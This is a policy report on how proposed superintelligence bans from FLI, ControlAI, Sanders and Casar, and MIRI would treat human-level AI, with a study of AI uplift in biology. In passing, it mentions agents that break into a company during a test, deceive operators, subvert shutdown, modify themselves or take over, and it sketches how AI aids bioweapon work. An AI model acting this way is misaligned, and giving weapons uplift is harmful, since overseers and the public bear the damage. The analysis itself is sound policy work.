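# Catastrophic risks from human-level AI that a ban on superintelligence would still permit

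## What is a superintelligence ban, and what kind of AI would it still allow?

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids building AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. It still allows less capable AI, including general systems that can do most desk work about as well as a competent person. The best-known call for such a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025 organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), an online forum post of 22 October, reproduces the letter's text.

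The letter's signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories as varied as the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. FLI's own poll found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

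FLI had previously proposed a much lower limit. In March 2023 it asked for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That would have stopped the leading companies immediately, whereas the 2025 letter would let them keep building more capable systems up to a point. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the letter, interprets it as not calling for a pause now or an end to building ordinary AI.

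### Where the line falls

The letter's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of the term, often shortened to ASI. But in FLI's press release, Hardin writes "most cognitive tasks", a much lower bar. Senator Bernie Sanders, who announced a ban bill in September 2026, speaks of "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A ban using the press release's wording would cover a system that is better than everyone at two thirds of mental tasks and mediocre at the rest, while one using the preamble's wording would allow it.

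A ban on superintelligence would still allow human-level general AI, or AGI, which can do most mental work about as well as a capable person without far exceeding people across the board. Definitions of AGI also vary. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, defines it as AI that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the company's latest flagship at the time met that standard. The disagreement hardly matters here, since the ban would allow AGI under either definition. In this report, "permitted AI" means any general system the ban would allow.

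A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a state. An existential catastrophe is harm from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or a permanent worldwide tyranny. A pandemic that killed two hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. The letter's preamble mixes the two, listing economic obsolescence, lost liberties, national security risks and extinction. Some of these harms could happen without a superintelligence.

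Some critics think the ban would in practice restrict systems well below superintelligence. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objects to forbidding superintelligence until it is proven safe, because he does not see how existing research could continue under that condition. He has a point, since nobody can show that a dangerous class of system is controllable without experimenting on something close to it. thezvi, who takes the other side of the argument, also reads the letter as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, which might well include having a human-level system design its own successor. Both readings mainly restrict frontier AI research, which a company selling human-level AI to hospitals, hedge funds or armies is not doing.

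### Uneven capability

An AI system can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, whereas a person who can prove new theorems can usually also check a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The programmer Simon Willison notes that it scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another hacking test, so its results vary widely even within one field.

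Results on ARC-AGI-3 show a different sort of unevenness. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player must explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that passes the game to the model and carries its notes from one turn to the next). It scored 99.9% with a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long sessions, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer moves than the median human.

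In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, saying that the games in its test have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model might qualify. The 37-point gap between harnesses ought to worry anyone drafting a ban, because the result of a legal test of superiority on essentially all tasks could depend on how the examiner handles the model's memory.

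Newer models have come out since Astra. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the new Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but this is comparable with 62.7% only if it was measured with the standard harness. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Models without that training gained 6 points a year.

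Performance is still uneven in these releases. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields but calls it bad at software engineering, presumably compared with rival models rather than with people. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. An employer would not accept that inconsistency from a human analyst. On a test of factual recall scored from −100 to +100, the best score reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) was 54.

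Because of this pattern, a rule based on the preamble, which requires superiority on essentially all tasks, would take effect only when a system's weakest areas have passed the best humans. But the danger a system poses in biology or hacking depends on its ability in that field. A model could therefore be the best hacker in the world and stay legal because it is unreliable with spreadsheets, and a developer who wanted to keep it legal would have a reason not to correct that weakness.

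Weak spots in an AI's abilities limit the damage it can do as well as the legal exposure under a ban, because most ways of causing mass harm take a mix of skills. They are a better safeguard against runaway agents than against malicious users. An AI agent working alone is stuck when it reaches something it cannot do, whereas a human attacker can do that part and leave the rest to the model. This protection also shrinks as developers fix the gaps.

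### Copies and speed

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers can hold. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. These agents are not human-level workers. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rates Claude as fully autonomous in none of this work.

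But suppose each agent did match a capable person and worked five times as fast. The fivefold speed is an assumption, and the true multiple would vary a good deal by task. An agent also runs 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as an employee who works about 40. Each agent would then do 21 weeks of a person's work in one calendar week, and 30,000 agents would do the work of 630,000 people, even though no single agent would be smarter than an ordinary professional.

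Copies and speed do different jobs in this sum. Take a project of 10,000 working weeks, about two centuries for one person, in which 1% of the steps must follow one another and the rest can go to as many workers as are available. With N workers, each running at k times the normal pace, the time needed is

T = 10,000 × (0.01 + 0.99/N) / k weeks.

For 30,000 human employees (k = 1), that comes to just over 100 weeks, nearly all of it spent on steps that cannot be divided among workers, so hiring more people would barely help. For 30,000 copies with k = 21, it comes to less than five weeks. A state or company with such a workforce could therefore finish in about a month what would take an equally large human organisation two years, and its rivals, regulators and police would have that month to notice.

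This calculation leaves out time spent waiting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that no amount of intelligence can reveal early what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. If a quarter of the steps that can't be divided in the example consist of waiting for cultures to grow or parts to arrive, the fast workforce needs about 29 weeks instead of five. Tasks done entirely on computers, such as hacking, avoid most of this delay.

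Anthropic's experience so far suggests that AI agents speed up research much less than their headcount implies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the company's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that it was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributes most of the gain to AI. Tens of thousands of agents have therefore about doubled the pace, rather than multiplying it by hundreds. Part of the reason is that the agents still cannot make the most important contributions to training a model on their own. A human-level agent could, which would bring the speedup closer to what the headcount implies.

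Whether such a workforce would count as a superintelligence depends on the definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence thinks about as fast as a person but is vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than other animals.

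The 30,000 copies are clearly not a quality superintelligence, and at five times human speed they fall far short of a speed superintelligence. Whether they are a collective superintelligence is harder to judge. Bostrom counts large companies and scientific communities as collective intelligences, but he set the bar for superintelligence far above them. A workforce equal to 630,000 people is about the size of a very large company, though it works without pause and its members share the same training and probably the same blind spots. With the example's numbers, it does not qualify. It probably would with thirty million copies or at a thousand times human speed, but Bostrom gave no numerical threshold.

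The preamble is even less helpful, because it leaves open what counts as the system. If an examiner tests one copy, the system is a human-level model and therefore legal. If the system is the whole deployment, it outperforms any individual on work that can be divided or has a deadline, but it may do no better than one copy on a problem that requires a single deep insight. It would then still not outperform everyone on essentially all tasks. Sanders's phrase "artificial mind" is singular, so it fits a group of copies even less well. A ban with any of these wordings would most likely allow the workforce in the example. Bostrom thought that either a fast mind or a large enough collective could eventually build the other kinds of superintelligence.

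### The hazards on the permitted side

AI that is legal, easy to copy and uneven in its abilities could create five hazards. Someone without the training to make a biological weapon could get the missing expertise from a model. Attackers could use permitted AI to find and exploit flaws in hospitals, banks and power grids faster than defenders repair them. Misaligned agents, which pursue ends their operators did not intend, could do large-scale damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A small group could seize lasting control of a state or an economy once AI did the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal would otherwise stop it. Even without an attack or coup, people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI took over the work that makes those institutions depend on them.

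## Do the actual ban proposals leave human-level AI untouched?

The Statement on Superintelligence would leave human-level AI alone, but most of the legal proposals for carrying out the idea would not. A bill in the UK Parliament would make it a crime to improve certain dangerous skills in AI systems far below superintelligence. A bill in the US Congress would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the risk of extinction from AI, would forbid training any new model above a fixed size. The UK bill and the treaty are much stricter about building new systems than about using existing ones, so both would leave some of the danger from permitted AI in place.

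### The UK bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, meaning it has no government sponsor. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and MPs often propose them to raise awareness of an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). The government will not back this one, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill is useful mainly as an example of how a statute might ban superintelligence. ControlAI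 released its draft before the bill was introduced, and the printed bill may differ from it in detail.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, not by its cognitive performance. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An AI better than everyone at essentially everything could presumably do that, so it would be illegal. A less intelligent system with the same power over the state would also be illegal, even if its power came from the number of its copies.

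The verb "circumvent" makes this definition broader than it first looks, because a system can circumvent the authorities without overpowering them. Read literally, the definition covers a hacking system that could evade the intelligence services and shut down the power grid, even if that system cannot write a decent business plan. A court might well choose a narrower reading, because the draft's stated purpose is to prevent superintelligence, not to outlaw hacking tools. ControlAI's own proposals are inconsistent on this point. The definition in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, written for a different bill, covers only systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

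Below superintelligence, the draft has a second tier of rules for "precursor skills", capabilities whose growth suggests that a system is approaching superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to designate four of them by regulation:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm
- acquiring financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

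Under the draft, a system has one of these skills only if it can exercise that skill "independently". The system meets that test if the human's part is nominal, if the human merely supplies resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or if the human otherwise lacks meaningful control over the steps that produce the result.

The draft covers more forms of assistance than the word "independently" suggests. A model that could guide a novice to a finished biological weapon has the precursor skill even if it does no lab work, because the novice only carries out its instructions. But when a virologist plans a weapons project herself and asks a model why an experiment failed, the model's help is no evidence of an independent skill, because she directs the important steps.

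It still misses a user between these two, such as a biology graduate who can do most of the work but needs help with the rest. A model might greatly increase her chance of success but be useless to the novice. The draft doesn't test for uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with existing tools such as web search. A model that could help only people who already know what they are doing would fall outside the weapons category.

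The financial skill has a much lower bar than the others. A system has it if it can independently obtain enough money, credit or revenue-generating activity to acquire services, staff or other resources, and the draft sets no minimum amount. A freelance translator who rents a website with her earnings would meet this test, and so would an AI agent that could find paid work online and pay for its own server. Any human-level agent ought to be able to do that. Unless the Home Secretary's regulations set a higher bar, human-level AI that can act alone will almost certainly have at least one precursor skill.

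That matters because the draft's main offence is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. The draft counts any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitation. A British company that trained a better autonomous hacking agent so that banks could test their own defences would commit the same offence as a company that set out to build a superintelligence. Neither the benefits it had in mind nor the fact that the work was part of research with another purpose would be a defence.

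Developers can also commit the offence through recklessness. Suppose a company trains a general model to be better at programming, which any human-level AI has to be good at, and finds that the model has also become a much better hacker. The draft then presumes that there was a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. The court must decide whether the company ignored that risk, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Failing to take the precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

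Those precautions would include filtering dangerous material out of training data and ensuring that training does not reward the forbidden skills. Developers would also have to watch for skills that are harmless in themselves but carry over to forbidden ones, as programming does to hacking. The Home Secretary must show that the rules go no further than the threats require, so the regulations might be milder than the offence sounds. The draft's penalty for skipping precautions mistakenly refers to section 13(7), which covers the minister's duty to review the government's own assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

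An individual who commits the main offence can be imprisoned for life. A company faces a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a further fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. The court must also order the models, data and hardware involved to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

Automated AI research carries the same penalties. ControlAI defines it as work in which an AI system decides or materially influences the goals or methods of AI development without a person approving them before each material stage. This could cover the AI research that Anthropic says Claude leads. Researchers in Britain could be committing a crime if they gave Claude a brief instruction and examined only the result, but not if they approved the design and methods before each stage. If thousands of fast agents needed this approval,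 they would spend much of their time waiting for it, which would remove much of the advantage of their numbers and speed.

A British developer could therefore still build a human-level chat assistant if it left out the four skills, but could hardly build a human-level agent. Running an existing agent or other model, even one with strong hacking skills, would not in itself be an offence under the draft, because the offence of deploying or operating a system applies only to superintelligence.

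The draft does give the Home Secretary an emergency power over systems in use. If a precursor skill reaches or approaches a level that poses a material risk to national security, the minister can order the developer or operator to stop or restrict the system for up to six months, and can renew the order. The minister can do this even if nobody has broken the law. Disobeying carries up to two years in prison. This power is the draft's best protection against AI below superintelligence, but it covers only systems with a precursor skill, so it would not apply to the model that helped the virologist or the graduate. It would also be hard to use against an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the minister would have to find every operator and give each one an order.

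The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom. A company that trained its model entirely in California and directed the work from there would break no British law, however strong the model's precursor skills. To address this, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide agreement and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on it in each half of every year. Until there is an agreement, it could be legal to use an American hacking agent in Britain even though developing one there is punishable by prison.

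### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed the definition of superintelligence in their bill during September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary released with their announcement on 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It would therefore ban human-level AI. But a press release from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which would leave systems that only equal it legal.

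When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition no longer used the word "match". Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their release, which defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". An Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. Judging by this part of the definition alone, the permanent ban would leave human-level AI legal.

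The bill is less clear about how much better than people a system may become, because "human cognitive performance" could refer to an average adult or to the best specialist in each field. Current models probably exceed the average adult in many domains, such as translation, mathematics and programming. If the standard is the average adult, the ban might already cover models on sale, and the bill directs a new federal department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If the standard is the best specialist, the ban is close to the Statement's, though with the lower bar of "most domains". The sponsors presumably don't mean to destroy today's chatbots, since Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

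The bill also counts a system as a superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. As in the British draft, the system does not have to be smarter than anyone. A million copies of a human-level system could qualify if together they could overthrow a government and a court treated them as one system.

The bill would also ban some systems that are not superintelligences. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would prohibit AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams'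 *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

This goes further on weapons than the British draft. Uplift means how much the model helps, regardless of whether the user is a novice, a graduate or a virologist. It is hard to decide how much uplift is enough. A good textbook also helps people who want to design weapons, so a rule with no minimum level of uplift could cover any model that knows a lot of biology. But a rule that requires proof that the model could take someone all the way to a working weapon would miss a lot of dangerous help.

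Deception is the more surprising item on the list, because any human-level system could deceive people, as capable people can. Current language models can already write a convincing lie for a novelist or a game designer. If the bill covers any system able to deceive, it bans human-level AI and most chatbots. Roll Call only paraphrases the list, and a workable statute would need a narrower criterion, such as a tendency to deceive the system's own operators. Human-level AI that is honest with its operators would then stay legal, but examiners would have to distinguish it from AI that isn't, and a system that is good at deceiving its operators might pass the test.

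The bill would add to these permanent prohibitions a pause on advanced AI development until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written its rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. The sponsors' summaries don't include a compute threshold (a legal limit based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training) or any other measure of which systems count as "advanced". The pause would apply to some AI below superintelligence, because otherwise it would add nothing to the ban.

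This part of the bill could do more about human-level AI than the definition that drew most of the attention, but its effect would depend on who runs the department. A president who disliked the pause could end it quickly by having the department issue lenient rules, while one who took the risks seriously could withhold approval from human-level systems for years. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. Developers would have to be able to remove these capabilities without ruining the rest of the model, which would be difficult for cyberattacks because programming well involves knowing how software breaks.

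A person who violated the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times.

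### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI capabilities from advancing, possibly for decades. The United States could not do this alone, because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a unilateral pause.

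The agreement mainly limits training compute, which inspectors can check more easily than intelligence. It would prohibit any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to prohibit new runs that use as much compute as some existing open-weight models did. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

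To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each runs at half its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a model that needs approval, but it would be very slow to build a banned one.

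A compute limit weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, within about 18 months a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could match gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times as many. Single inventions can bring bigger jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about 7.2, as much as nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

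The agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. Work on more capable general models would be illegal, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call this unfortunate but necessary, since a limit on computing power alone would let capabilities keep growing through better algorithms. They think inspectors could enforce the research restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. That seems optimistic, because if current models can already lead part of Anthropic's research, the number of possible contributors also depends on how many copies of those models are running.

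These restrictions deliberately cover much more than superintelligence. The agreement aims to halt progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict the scale at which dangerous abilities will appear, so a limit set close to where danger is expected would probably be too high. Critics can accept both points and still object that the limits would also stop human-level systems that never do AI research, including some that might speed up medicine.

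The agreement is far more permissive about existing models. People could keep using them, and monitored data centres could keep running them. Scher and colleagues assume that governments act before a dangerous model exists. They admit that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe when used, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures than their framework contains.

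The models that remain legal therefore become more dangerous the longer the coalition waits to sign, even though the treaty's wording stays the same. An agreement signed in late 2025 would have left that year's models in circulation. One signed in late November 2026 would leave GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 available, with all the hacking ability that companies have trained into their models since. A freeze would still help somewhat, because defenders could prepare for attackers whose tools had stopped improving.

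Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks, biological weapons, wars and extreme concentrations of power among the risks of advanced AI, but judge that humanity could probably survive them. The agreement they propose is mainly meant to prevent a permanent takeover by misaligned AI. They also argue that a halt would reduce the other risks, and suggest that governments could require progress on misuse and power concentration before lifting it.

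### Five systems under four sets of rules

Five imaginary systems show how these differences would work out. None of them outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks.

The biology assistant helps trained scientists with pathogens but could not guide a novice. The hacking agent breaks into networks without human direction and is mediocre at most other things. The unreliable fleet is 30,000 copies of a human-level agent that can earn money online and sometimes pursues goals its operators did not intend. The loyal model obeys one head of government, and its copies can do the work of officials and police analysts. The office system drafts letters and processes invoices while staff make the decisions.

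The table compares the Statement's wording, ControlAI's draft, the American bill as its sponsors and Roll Call described it in late September, and the MIRI agreement. Its entries are based on three assumptions: the rules are in force where the developer works, a new system would take more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and the American rule on deception covers only systems that tend to deceive their operators.

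| System | Statement | UK draft | US bill | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology assistant | Legal | Legal | Illegal if it gives uplift for weapons design | Illegal to train; legal if it runs on an existing model |
| Hacking agent | Legal | Illegal to develop; legal to run unless the minister intervenes or it can defeat the authorities | Pause, then approval; the department supervises removal of the hacking ability | Same |
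| Unreliable fleet | Legal, if each copy counts separately | Probably illegal to develop; legal to run unless the minister intervenes or it can defeat the authorities | Pause, then approval; illegal if the agents deceive operators or modify themselves | Same |
| Loyal model | Legal | Legal unless it has a precursor skill or can displace the police or army | Pause, then approval by the president's own department | Same |
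| Office system | Legal | Legal | Pause if "advanced", then approval | Same |

Only the Statement would ban superintelligence alone. ControlAI's draft restricts the use of superintelligence only, apart from the emergency power, but its restrictions on development also cover less capable AI. The American bill's permanent ban became roughly superintelligence-only when the sponsors dropped the word "match", but its pause, approval system and ban on precursor characteristics all apply to less capable AI. The MIRI agreement would ban new human-level general AI for as long as the agreement lasted, unless someone built it with fewer than 10²⁴ operations.

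The biology assistant is legal in Britain because a scientist stays in charge, but it would be illegal in America, where the test is how much the model helps. The American test makes more sense for a government worried about weapons, since a pandemic would do the same harm whoever directed the experiments. However, it is much harder to apply. An examiner can see whether a person approved each step, but measuring how much the model helps requires a trial that compares people who have it with people who don't.

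The hacking agent shows the opposite weakness. Under ControlAI's draft, the agent's developer would go to prison, but someone who wanted to attack a hospital could legally run a copy trained abroad until the Home Secretary intervened. Ordinary criminal law would still forbid the attack itself.

None of the four texts limits how many copies of a model can run. The UK draft would make large suppliers of computing power keep a register of their customers, and the MIRI agreement would put inspectors in data centres, so officials could notice a very large deployment. But the MIRI inspectors would mainly check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones, and 30,000 agents running on an old model would pass. A company could therefore respond to a freeze on smarter models by running more copies of the ones it has.

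The loyal model is the hardest case for any ban that relies on governments to enforce it. ControlAI's draft binds the Crown, so ministers who built a system able to displace the police would be breaking the law. But the Home Secretary holds the emergency powers and would have to use them against colleagues. Under the American bill, a cabinet department whose head answers to the president would grant approval. The MIRI agreement would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would check how governments train AI, but not how they use it on their own citizens.

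Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, including central control of AI chips and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a fair answer to someone who would rather race to build superintelligence, but it doesn't address the danger from a ruler who can already replace disobedient officials with copies of a model that the agreement leaves in use.

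## Could permitted AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Permitted AI can probably give some help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, and it is likely to help a trained scientist more than a beginner. Nobody has publicly shown that it can get a beginner through the whole process. In the largest public experiment, beginners with AI were no better at completing the core steps of making a virus than beginners with only the internet. But the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect, and it used models from mid-2025. A ban on superintelligence would do little to reduce this risk, because the help that matters is the kind an experienced colleague could give, which doesn't require superintelligence.

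### Where AI could help

A would-be attacker could use AI for planning, troubleshooting or design. Planning means finding the relevant science and working out what skills, equipment and people a project needs. A search engine finds the same papers, but a model can also explain them and answer questions. Troubleshooting matters because experiments often fail for reasons that published methods don't mention. Someone working in secret can't ask colleagues for help, as a researcher in a good laboratory would, but could ask a model that diagnoses failures.

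Design means proposing new biological molecules or altering known ones. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect bacteria, and the work could lead to new treatments.

None of this requires superintelligence. Thousands of human scientists can plan and troubleshoot experiments, and the Statement on Superintelligence would allow even an AI that was brilliant at designing genomes but mediocre at other work.

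The danger added by AI's help depends on who receives it. There are far more beginners than experts, but nearly all beginners would fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a beginner's chance of success fivefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and only doubles an expert's, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. Helping one expert then adds as much danger as helping 250 beginners. Experts who want to commit mass murder are presumably very rare, so it is hard to say which group adds more to the danger. Even a very good study of beginners can't show how much AI would help experts.

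### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

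The participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but had to teach themselves everything else. They worked with a harmless virus common in gene therapy and attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

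Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They chose this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

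Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, and it succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from text. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped them.

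The models were weakest on the DNA assembly task, where they often recommended the wrong materials. A trained biologist might have caught these mistakes, but a beginner has little knowledge to check the recommendations against.

The low completion rates also make the main result weak evidence that the effect is small. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

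### From one step to a whole project

A weapons project has many steps, so a modest gain at each could add up to a large one. Take a project with five steps, all of which must succeed, and assume that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. The chance of finishing is the product of the five separate chances. If AI multiplies each of them by r, it multiplies the chance of finishing by r⁵:

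- with the central estimate, 1.4⁵ is about 5.4
- with the bottom of the interval, 0.74⁵ is about 0.2
- with the top of the interval, 2.62⁵ is about 123.

A beginner with a 30% chance of success at each step would have about a 1 in 410 chance of finishing without AI help. Using the central estimate of AI's effect, that chance rises to about 1 in 77. But the same calculation is also consistent with AI cutting the chance by four fifths, perhaps by leading people to try approaches that don't work, or raising it more than a hundredfold.

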